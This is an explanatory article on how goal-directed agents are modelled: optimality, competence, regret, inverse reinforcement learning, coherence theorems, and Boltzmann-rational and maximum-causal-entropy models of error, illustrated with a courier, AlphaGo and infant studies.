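# Optimality and competence as assumptions about goal-directed AI agents

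## What it means to explain an agent's behaviour by its goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program that plays a board game. People often explain what an agent does by naming its goal. A commuter runs to catch a train, and a chess program gives up a pawn to attack the king. Such explanations rely on a second assumption, rarely stated, about how well the agent pursues its goal. The simplest version is that the agent does as well as anything could in its position, and a good deal of theory starts from this assumption.

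Adam Shimi's blog post *Focus* (2020) gives an example of how equating having a goal with reaching it can mislead. It seems natural to say that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, aims to win, and against most opponents this description correctly predicts that it will. But AlphaGo would lose repeatedly to AlphaZero, a later and stronger DeepMind program. An observer who equates having a goal with reaching it would then have to conclude that AlphaGo no longer aims to win, although only its opponent has changed. Shimi therefore proposed measuring trying separately from succeeding, with a quantity called focus.

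Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, needed eight hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero also won 60 games and lost 40 in a match against AlphaGo Zero, a program developed between the two that had trained for three days. The match had no draws, so with perfect play one colour must always win, and a perfect player would never lose with that colour. AlphaZero lost 19 games as White and 21 as Black, so it was not playing perfectly either, but "it is trying to win" is still a good description of both programs.

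### Policies, rewards and regret

Researchers mostly use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards, to separate an agent's goal from its success. RL's basic model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list six components of an MDP: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the probabilities of each starting state, the reward function R, and a discount rate γ.

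An agent's behaviour is its policy, written π, a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The reward function represents the agent's goal by scoring what happens at each step. AlphaZero's reward, for example, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards are an observer's way of writing down a goal, and the agent need not contain them. Skalse and Abate point out that some goals can't be written this way, because no reward function expresses certain natural preferences.

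The return of one run through the problem is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task could go on forever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If a task has a fixed end, γ can be 1.

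Because chance plays a part, what counts is the expected return, the average of G over all the runs that a policy might produce:

J(π) = E(G | π)

An optimal policy, π∗, is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. There may be several. For large problems, finding one can take more computation than anyone has. Regret measures how far a policy falls short, and *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the usual formula:

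Regret(π) = J(π∗) − J(π)

Regret is the expected return an agent gives up by following its own policy instead of the best one. The first term is the same for every policy, so lowering regret is equivalent to raising expected return. But regret is easier to interpret, because an expected return of 5 is hard to judge without knowing whether the best available was 5 or 50.

Optimality concerns average performance, so an optimal agent can fail on a given day and a poor one can get lucky. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy optimal if it maximises J. In their 2024 paper, they also require the policy to choose well in every state, including states it never visits. A policy that maximises J can still choose badly in states that its own choices keep it from reaching. An observer could not tell such a policy from one that meets the stricter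 standard until something pushed the agent off its usual path.

### The triangle of environment, goal and policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents the environment, the goal and the policy as the corners of a triangle. Given any two, one can try to work out the third.

Planning means deriving a policy from an environment and a goal, as a navigation app does when it takes a map and a destination and returns a route. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the goal from the environment and the policy, as when someone who knows the map watches a driver's route and works out where the driver is headed. Richens and colleagues added the remaining direction, inferring the environment from the goal and the policy. If a local driver is hurrying to the station and avoids the bridge, the bridge is probably slow or shut. An observer who reasons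 this way recovers a world model, meaning information about how the environment responds to actions.

Each of these inferences needs a behavioural model as well as two corners. A behavioural model is an assumption that links an agent's goal to its actions. In IRL the need is plain, because an observer can't infer the destination of a driver who turns at random. For humans the true link is enormously complicated, and Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of it would settle many of the main questions of fields such as cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Likewise, we can learn about the bridge from a driver who avoids it only if the driver knows the town and cares about the time. Planning can do without a behavioural model only when the planner is giving advice, because then it just has to compute the best policy. An observer who uses that policy to forecast what an actual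 agent will do is assuming that the agent does what is best for its goal.

Even a correct behavioural model may not identify a unique goal. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), start from the most basic form of the IRL question: given a known environment and an optimal policy, which reward function makes that policy optimal? A reward function that gives the same reward for everything is always a valid answer, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. According to Richens and colleagues, fully determining the reward requires optimal behaviour in several environments, and fully determining the environment requires optimal behaviour for several goals.

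An inference about an agent's goal can go wrong in two ways. Ambiguity leaves the observer with several candidate goals that all fit the behaviour. Misspecification, where the behavioural model doesn't match how the agent really acts, can leave the observer confident in a single goal that is wrong. More data of the same kind does not necessarily fix either problem.

### A courier at a junction

A small example shows the role of the behavioural model. A courier stands at a junction in a ring-shaped corridor, eight steps around, with a parcel for either a red door or a blue door. The observer initially considers the two doors equally likely to be the destination. Delivering the parcel to the correct door earns 10, and every step costs 1. Turning left leads to the red door in 3 steps and the blue door in 5, and turning right leads to the blue door in 3 steps and the red door in 5. Rewards are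 not discounted (γ = 1).

The value of a turn is the expected return from making it and then acting as well as possible. Here nothing is random, so the value is just the payment less the steps:

| Parcel is for | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Red door | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Blue door | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The courier turns right. If the parcel is for the blue door, this turn is worth 7, and no other turn is better. If the parcel is for the red door, it is worth 5, which is 2 less than the best turn.

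What should the observer conclude? Blue is the tempting answer, but the question is how firmly to hold it. Since red and blue began with equal chances, Bayes' rule makes the odds after the turn very simple:

P(blue | right) / P(red | right) = P(right | blue) / P(right | red)

The right-hand side contains the probability that a courier bound for the blue door turns right and the probability that a courier bound for the red door does. The observer can work out the 7 and the 5 from the map and the payments, but needs a behavioural model to get these probabilities. The observer has to take a position on whether it matters that the worse turn is worse by only 2, and on whether it would matter if the courier were tired, new to the building, or able to see only two steps ahead. Ignoring these factors is also a position.

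The example deliberately makes the observer's task easier by allowing only two goals. This excludes most of the ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe, such as the possibility that the courier is paid the same whatever happens. Any remaining disagreement about the answer is about how couriers choose.

### Optimality, competence and their uses

To assume optimality is to assume that the agent's regret is zero. To assume competence is to assume only that its performance reaches some stated level, with no claim that this is the best possible. Richens and colleagues state a version of competence for agents that either achieve a goal or fail to:

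P(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success under the best policy)

Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot would do one or the other 80 per cent of the time, a competent robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Setting δ to 0 requires optimal performance, and setting it to 1 allows any performance.

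Formally, optimality is the strictest grade of competence, but the two assumptions work quite differently in practice. An observer who assumes optimality knows which actions to expect, except when several are equally good. Assuming competence only limits how much the agent loses overall, not where the losses occur. A robot that succeeds 72 per cent of the time might be slightly clumsy at every repair, or it might handle nine faults in ten as well as possible and be hopeless with the rest.

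How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the assumption for, and three uses are worth keeping apart.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had two motives when they posed the problem in 2000. They wanted models of how people and animals learn, and they wanted reward functions from which to build agents that behave well in a particular domain. They also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. Telling a courier to take a parcel to the blue door is shorter than listing a turn for every junction in the building, and the instruction still applies when the courier starts from somewhere else. Skalse and Abate distinguish copying an agent from understanding it. An engineer who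 wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver can accept a false account of the driver's motives if the machine drives well. A wrong behavioural model does much more harm when the aim is to learn what a person values, because then the account of their motives has to be true.

An observer who already has an agent's goal in mind may want to predict what the agent will do next, usually in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, regard goals and beliefs as the natural tools for this, especially in situations that nobody can test exhaustively in advance. Their results assume both competence and optimality, but even then the agent's past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment.

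Rohin Shah's post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows why good past performance is not enough to establish that an agent is pursuing a goal. Two programs play tic-tac-toe identically, but one searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a huge table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program adapts and still plays perfectly, while the other keeps using its old table and loses to almost anyone. An observer could therefore have been certain that both programs were optimal under the original rules and still have been wrong to explain the second program's moves by a goal of winning.

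A courier that turns right at every junction, whatever the parcel, may not have a goal at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea to measure the extent to which a system is pursuing a goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers which goal it is pursuing. The measure allows for every level of competence, so an agent does not have to be optimal to count as goal-directed. An earlier test by Orseau and colleagues, which Xu and Rivera describe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), computes the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device".

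AlphaGo lost some games even though its goal was to win, so results alone are a poor guide to whether an agent has a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through small mazes with optimal ones. They caution that steady failure may come from limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) make the same point with toy blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where an agent that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower but may still be doing its best.

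Rajcic and Søgaard go further. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they argue that neither watching a system's behaviour nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, that is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify that a system has or lacks a goal, but less of a problem for prediction. We can check a prediction that the courier will stop at the blue door by seeing where the courier stops, whatever "having a goal" means.

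## The view that an agent should be modelled as optimal

The simplest behavioural model assumes the agent has zero regret. An observer who adopts it needs to know only the agent's goal and how its environment responds. Weaker assumptions require more information, such as how often the agent makes mistakes or how far ahead it plans, which the observer may not have for an unfamiliar agent.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* condenses this into a single expression. With P for the transition probabilities, it reads:

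π = f(γ, R, P)

To evaluate f, the observer solves an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. It equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and the optimal action in each state is the one that attains the maximum. The calculation doesn't refer to the agent's inner workings, so the forecast is the same for a search program, a neural network or a person with the same goal. This is a large part of the view's appeal. Assuming optimality also makes theorems easier to prove, including several on whether agents tend to seek power.

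People often choose differently on different days in what looks like the same situation, which seems to count against modelling them as optimal. Economists who study choices over time usually reply that the observer sees less than the agent does. A commuter who drives on some mornings and takes the bus on others may be following a consistent rule based on the weather or early meetings, but the choices look random to a researcher who has no record of either. This explanation is often plausible, though it makes the assumption of optimality harder to refute.

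Economists accept that because the assumption lets them predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to learn from past changes what a cut would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

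### Acting as if optimal

Daniel Dennett described a similar procedure in everyday life and called it the intentional stance. We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it is trying to win, finding the best move and expecting it to play that one. Working out the move from the physics of its circuits or the details of its program would take far too long. The intentional stance works here without any knowledge of the program, provided that the program is good at chess.

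The economist Milton Friedman defended maximisation on similar grounds in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. An expert billiards player shoots as if solving equations for the paths of the balls, so we can predict the shots from the equations even though the player doesn't solve them. Friedman held that we should judge a theory by its predictions, and so we shouldn't reject profit maximisation just because real firms don't calculate the price that maximises profit. He also argued that firms that stray too far from that price tend to go out of business.

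Friedman's example depends on the billiard player being an expert. The defence also covers only forecasts, so an observer who wants to learn what a person values still needs a true account of the person's motives.

People assume from very early in life that agents act optimally, whether or not the assumption is true. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe review experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues on infants too young to talk. One group of infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, always by nearly the shortest path. A second group saw the same curved jump with nothing in the way. In the test, the obstacle stood off to one side, and the circle took either the familiar curved path or a new straight one. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, and the first group looked longer at the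 curved path, although they had seen it many times. The second group looked equally long at both paths.

In another experiment, an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants copied the odd method a week later. When she was holding a blanket around herself, most used their hands instead. Baker and colleagues conclude that infants expect an agent to take the most efficient route to its goal. If an agent keeps using an inefficient method without needing to, infants treat the method as part of the goal.

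These experiments are evidence about how observers think, and the assumption that agents act efficiently can still be false even if it comes naturally. But Baker and colleagues argue that the assumption is useful because it lets an observer work out the path an agent will take around a moved obstacle without having seen it. An observer who only records which actions go with which goals needs a lot of data, and the record is of little use once the obstacle moves.

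### From consistent choices to maximisation

The arguments so far treat optimality as a useful description. Representation theorems offer something stronger, by showing that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses exactly as a maximiser would. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

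- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

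If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u, a way of scoring outcomes, such that

the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)]

Conversely, the post *There are no coherence theorems* notes that an agent that violates any of the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases where the probabilities are not given. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, his theorem derives from them both a utility function and the probabilities the agent implicitly assigns to events.

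The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them leads to losses. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, this person pays to swap it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the original drink and three pennies fewer. This is a good argument for transitivity, but it doesn't establish all four axioms. Someone who cannot rank two careers violates completeness, but can avoid such losses by never accepting an option worse than one already turned down. Similar arguments about bets, known as Dutch book arguments, don't establish all four axioms either. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

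An agent can also maximise in Savage's sense and still have nonzero regret, because it maximises according to its own probabilities, which may be wrong. For example, a courier who wrongly believes that the red door is on the right will turn right to deliver a parcel there, which wastes two steps without violating any of Savage's axioms.

Competition and training might close some of these gaps. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that inconsistent agents do worse by their own standards, so design, selection and competition push agents towards consistency. The argument looks strongest for agents much more capable than people. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah explains that if we could spot an exploitable inconsistency in such an agent, the agent could presumably spot it too, and would fix it if that was worth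 the trouble. Shah then criticises the conclusions others draw from this argument.

On this account, optimality is a limit that improving agents approach. But the pressure to correct a mistake depends on how much the agent loses by it. A courier with parcels for the red door who turns the wrong way one time in ten loses an average of 0.2 per delivery, out of a possible 7. A rival could undercut a courier who did much worse, but a slip that lost only a thousandth of a step might persist indefinitely. Whether the training of today's AI systems exerts enough pressure to produce maximisers is an empirical question.

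### Inferring a reward function from optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell used optimality in the opposite direction, to get from behaviour to a goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case there are finitely many states, the reward R depends only on the state, and the observer knows what the agent does in every state. Call the agent's chosen action a₁ in each state, and let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when it takes that action. The value of each state under the agent's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

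V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here V and R are lists with one entry per state, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The policy is optimal exactly when the agent could not gain by switching to another action a in any state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the step that makes this easy to check. The agent collects the current state's reward whatever it does next, so that reward drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters. For every alternative action a, then, P₁V must be at least as large as PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

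(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The observer knows everything in this expression except R, which enters linearly, so a computer can search the solutions efficiently. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) state the same requirement in terms of whole policies, saying that under the right reward function, the agent's policy must earn at least as much as every other policy. Checking single actions takes far less work. In a corridor with eight positions and two directions, it requires 8 inequalities, while comparing the policy with every other fixed rule requires 255.

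An agent can choose at each step which of two rooms to be in next, and it always chooses the second. For this policy the condition simplifies to R₂ ≥ R₁, so the observer learns only that the second room is at least as rewarding as the first. Rewards of 0 and 1 for the first and second rooms satisfy the condition, as do 0 and 1,000, or −3 and −2.

Rewards of 5 and 5 also satisfy the condition, as any constant reward does. If every state gives a reward of c, the agent receives c at each step whatever it does, so every policy has value c/(1 − γ). The two sides of each comparison are then equal, which the condition allows because an optimal policy only has to be at least as good as the alternatives. Replacing ≥ with > would exclude constant rewards but still allow 5 and 5.001, which is hardly more informative.

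Among the solutions, Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a useful reward function should clearly distinguish desired policies from undesired ones. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule assigns 0 to the first room and 1 to the second. The answer is sensible, but the agent's behaviour fits 0.5 and 0.6 equally well, so the extra precision comes from the observer's idea of what goals are like.

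The courier at the junction is an easier case, because the observer has already narrowed the goals to two. For an optimal courier, P(right | blue) is 1 and P(right | red) is 0, so a single right turn proves that the parcel is for the blue door. The loss from a wrong turn was 2 steps in the example, but a right turn would prove the same thing if the loss were a hundredth of a step.

Now suppose the courier takes one step to the right, turns round and walks to the red door. An optimal courier would never do this with either parcel, so both probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. An observer who still assumes optimality must add a third goal, such as reading a noticeboard one step to the right and then delivering to the red door. The walk is optimal for that goal, because the red door is four steps from the noticeboard in either direction. The infants who copied the forehead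 press seem to have reasoned in a similar way.

### Whether optimality predicts anything

There is always a goal that will do this job, and Shah gives a recipe for it. Take any policy at all, and let h be the history of everything that has happened so far. Define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an agent 1, the highest possible score, at each step where it follows that policy, so every agent is optimal for some utility function. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, which is optimal for a function that rewards each twitch. Calling an agent optimal without saying for which function therefore does not rule out any behaviour. A courier who has turned right at ten junctions in a row has so far acted optimally for both "always turn right" and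 "turn right ten times, then left".

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the corresponding result for Markov decision processes: in any environment, every policy is optimal under some reward function. If the policy is deterministic, the reward function can make it the only optimal policy. This is worse for the observer than the constant reward, which is easy to recognise because it makes every policy optimal. A reward for doing exactly what the agent did can make the observed policy better than the alternatives by any margin. Allowing for randomness doesn't help. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. In the standard economic model, where hidden influences make choices look random, this reward fits the behaviour perfectly,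 but it generally differs from the true reward and may give false forecasts when the environment changes.

The representation theorems have the same problem, because they don't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories, the person who paid three pennies to get back to tea may have enjoyed the trading. No observed sequence of choices can then show that anyone is inconsistent, since no history occurs twice. Shah accepts that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, but sees no reason to assume in advance that an AI system cares only about snapshots.

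Shah's post disputes only the inference from intelligence alone to goal-directedness, and leaves aside a separate argument that people are particularly likely to build AI systems that pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical reply, accepts that maximising some utility function is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed, since any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It objects that Shah overlooks an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

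### Restricting the goals

The hypothesis of optimality can exclude some behaviour if we limit which goals count, for example by admitting only goals about outcomes. Suppose that the agent in the two-room example now paces, changing rooms at every step. A reward for moving would make pacing the only optimal policy, but that reward depends on the agent's actions. If rewards can depend only on the room, pacing is optimal only when both rooms give the same reward (R₁ = R₂), because leaving the first room requires the second to be worth at least as much, and leaving the second requires the reverse. An observer who admits only rewards for being in a room, and excludes constant ones, can therefore conclude that the pacing agent is not optimal for any admitted reward.

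MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect with their measure of goal-directedness. In a small grid world, they replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves, from 10 to 90 per cent, with random ones. As the moves approached pure chance, the policy stopped appearing goal-directed with respect to any utility function over states. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, and the measured goal-directedness of optimal policies fell. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming to succeed, and in the extreme case of a constant reward, no agent can fail.

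The other option is to favour simple goals. In a building with 1,000 junctions and two possible turns at each, specifying an arbitrary table of turns takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, while picking out one of 1,000 doors takes about ten. Shah's recipe produces a goal that takes as long to specify as the table. If the courier's turns all lead efficiently to one door, the goal of reaching that door explains them far better. If the turns are haphazard, no door explains them, and the observer can conclude that the courier is probably not optimising anything simple. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses sparse rewards, such as those attached to only 1 per cent of the possible moves, as a stand-in for simple ones. It then measures how much more probable the observed policy is if the agent is optimal for a random sparse reward than if it is optimal for a random reward of any kind.

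*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is a post about a robot that finds whatever looks blue and fires a laser at it. The post says that explaining this behaviour as the goal of minimising blue in the robot's current visual system, with an exception for holograms, is overfitting, like bending a curve to pass through every data point. On the post's account, the robot is running its program rather than minimising anything.

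Both restrictions answer the objection that the assumption is empty, but each adds a claim about the agent that doesn't follow from optimality. Some ordinary goals concern actions, such as getting a contract without lying. The line between actions and outcomes is also easy to blur. If a camera records the courier's route, the route becomes part of the building's state. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the goal. "The red door" is a short goal only for an observer who already divides the building into doors and colours. So Shah is right about optimality on its own, and the defensible version of the view is a joint hypothesis that the agent has a fairly simple goal and pursues it without error.

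An agent that makes a clear mistake in pursuing a goal can't both have that goal and be optimal, so an observer who assumed both must give up one assumption. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, sixteen adults watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points. In one condition, the first run was consistent with either going straight to the cheese or passing through a particular unmarked spot on the way, and the later runs all took a detour through that spot. After the first run, the adults expected the mouse to head straight for the cheese next time. With each further run, they grew more confident that it would take the detour. An observer who strictly assumed optimality would have ruled out the simple goal of reaching the cheese at the first unnecessary detour. The adults may have been cautious partly because they were unsure where the detour point was, but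 Baker and colleagues also allowed for error in their model. It favours simple goals at the outset and assumes only that the mouse is more likely to make a good move than a bad one.

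## The view that an agent is optimal apart from random error

The adults who watched the mouse allowed for the possibility that it had made a mistake. An observer can build the same allowance into the behavioural model by assuming that the agent usually acts well but sometimes errs at random, and errs less often when the error would cost more. The standard version of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which borrows a formula from statistical physics. Skalse and Abate write it as a probability proportional to the exponential of β times an action's optimal value. In full:

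P(a | s) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q∗(s, b))

Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The 7s and 5s in the courier example are values of this kind. The sum runs over all the actions available in s. The parameter β is zero or positive and sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. Some authors call β the temperature and others use that word for 1/β, so it helps to check which convention a formula uses.

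The limits of the formula are easier to see in terms of losses. Let ℓ(a) be the value of the best action minus the value of a. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of β times the best value gives

P(a | s) = exp(−β ℓ(a)) / Σ_b exp(−β ℓ(b))

Boltzmann rationality ranges from uniformly random choice to optimal choice, depending on β. When β is 0, every exponential equals 1, so an agent with n actions takes each with probability 1/n. As β grows, the exponential for any action with a positive loss shrinks towards 0, while the exponential for a best action stays at 1. In the limit, the agent takes only best actions, choosing among them with equal probability if several tie.

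### The courier with errors

For the courier at the junction, the worse turn loses 2. A courier bound for the red door turns right with probability 1/(1 + exp(2β)), and a courier bound for the blue door does so with the remaining probability. Because the observer began with equal chances for the two doors, Bayes' rule gives these results after a right turn:

| β | P(right, if bound for blue) | P(right, if bound for red) | Probability of red after a right turn |
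|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Two observers can agree about the map, the payments and the turn, and still differ by a factor of three on the chance that the parcel is for the red door, because one set β to 1 and the other to 0.25. The turn doesn't show which of them is right. Under the model, each additional right turn from the same junction with a parcel for the same door multiplies the odds on blue by exp(2β), so four turns at β = 0.25 change the odds as much as one turn at β = 1.

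Behaviour alone doesn't determine β either, because the formula contains only the product of β and the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an observer can't distinguish a careless courier with a lot at stake from a careful one with little at stake.

### What the error term buys

Under strict optimality, neither delivery could explain why the courier took one step right, then turned round and walked to the red door. With β at 1, every step has some probability whichever door is the destination. Multiplying these probabilities together makes the walk about 7.4 times as likely for the red door as for the blue one, so the observer gives red a probability of 0.88 without inventing a noticeboard. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this tolerance of suboptimal steps as important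 for modelling people, who often depart from the optimum in complex tasks.

The model also accounts for how bad a mistake is, which strict optimality ignores. If the wrong turn lost only a hundredth of a step, a courier with β = 1 bound for the red door would make it almost half the time, so an observer would learn almost nothing from seeing which way the courier turned. If the wrong turn lost 10 steps, the courier would make it about once in 22,000 deliveries, so seeing it would be strong evidence that the courier was bound for the blue door instead.

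Random errors can make a goal easier to infer. If an optimal agent always chooses the second of two rooms, we can infer only that the second is at least as rewarding as the first. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 instead chooses the second room three times in four, the logarithm of its odds, ln 3, must equal 0.9 × (R₂ − R₁), so the second room's reward is higher by 1.22. A constant reward no longer fits, because it would make the agent choose each room half the time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. The gain depends on knowing β and on the errors following the formula.

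### From hidden tastes to maximum entropy

The Boltzmann formula is older than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in 1973 from a different starting point, random utility, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to choices made over time.

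Random utility puts into mathematics the economists' reply that the agent makes no mistakes and the observer just sees less. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the derivation. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing consideration hidden from the observer. If these hidden terms are independent draws from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, with spread σ, then the observer sees

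P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

This is the Boltzmann form with β = 1/σ. A commuter who takes the slower route on 12 per cent of mornings may be making errors or responding sensibly to the weather. The records could be identical in both cases, but an adviser should correct the commuter only in the first. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, by Ortega and Braun, which treats the formula as the best policy for an agent with limited energy to spend on comparing its options.

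Machine learning arrived at nearly the same model through the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most uncertain probability distribution that still fits the data. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applied the principle to behaviour. The observer first records averages of certain features, such as steps walked and parcels delivered. Many policies would reproduce these averages, and Ziebart and colleagues select the one whose choices are most random given what the agent knows at each step. This randomness is the policy's causal entropy. The selected policy satisfies

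Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp Q_soft(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

The second line replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoother function, which makes the model differ from Boltzmann rationality. Q∗ is the value of an action if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, whereas Q_soft is the value if the agent keeps choosing at random, plus a bonus for having options. Suppose that turning left leads to a corridor worth 5, and turning right leads to a second junction with two corridors worth 5 each. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 turns either way with probability 1/2. Under maximum causal entropy, the second junction is worth 5 + log 2, about 5.69, and the agent turns right with probability 2/3. Rust's economic model gives the same answer for a more intuitive reason. Having a choice at the second junction is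 worth something because some passing consideration will probably favour one of the two corridors when the agent gets there.

The word "causal" refers to a correction of an earlier version of the method, which in effect let the agent choose how chance events turn out. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a safe path leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads with equal probability to the same reward or to −100. The earlier version treats the good outcome as something the agent can obtain for a small fixed penalty, so it can predict that an impatient agent will take the shortcut, even though the shortcut's expected reward is much lower. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the flaw to counting the environment's randomness as part of the agent's. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, each made without knowledge of the future.

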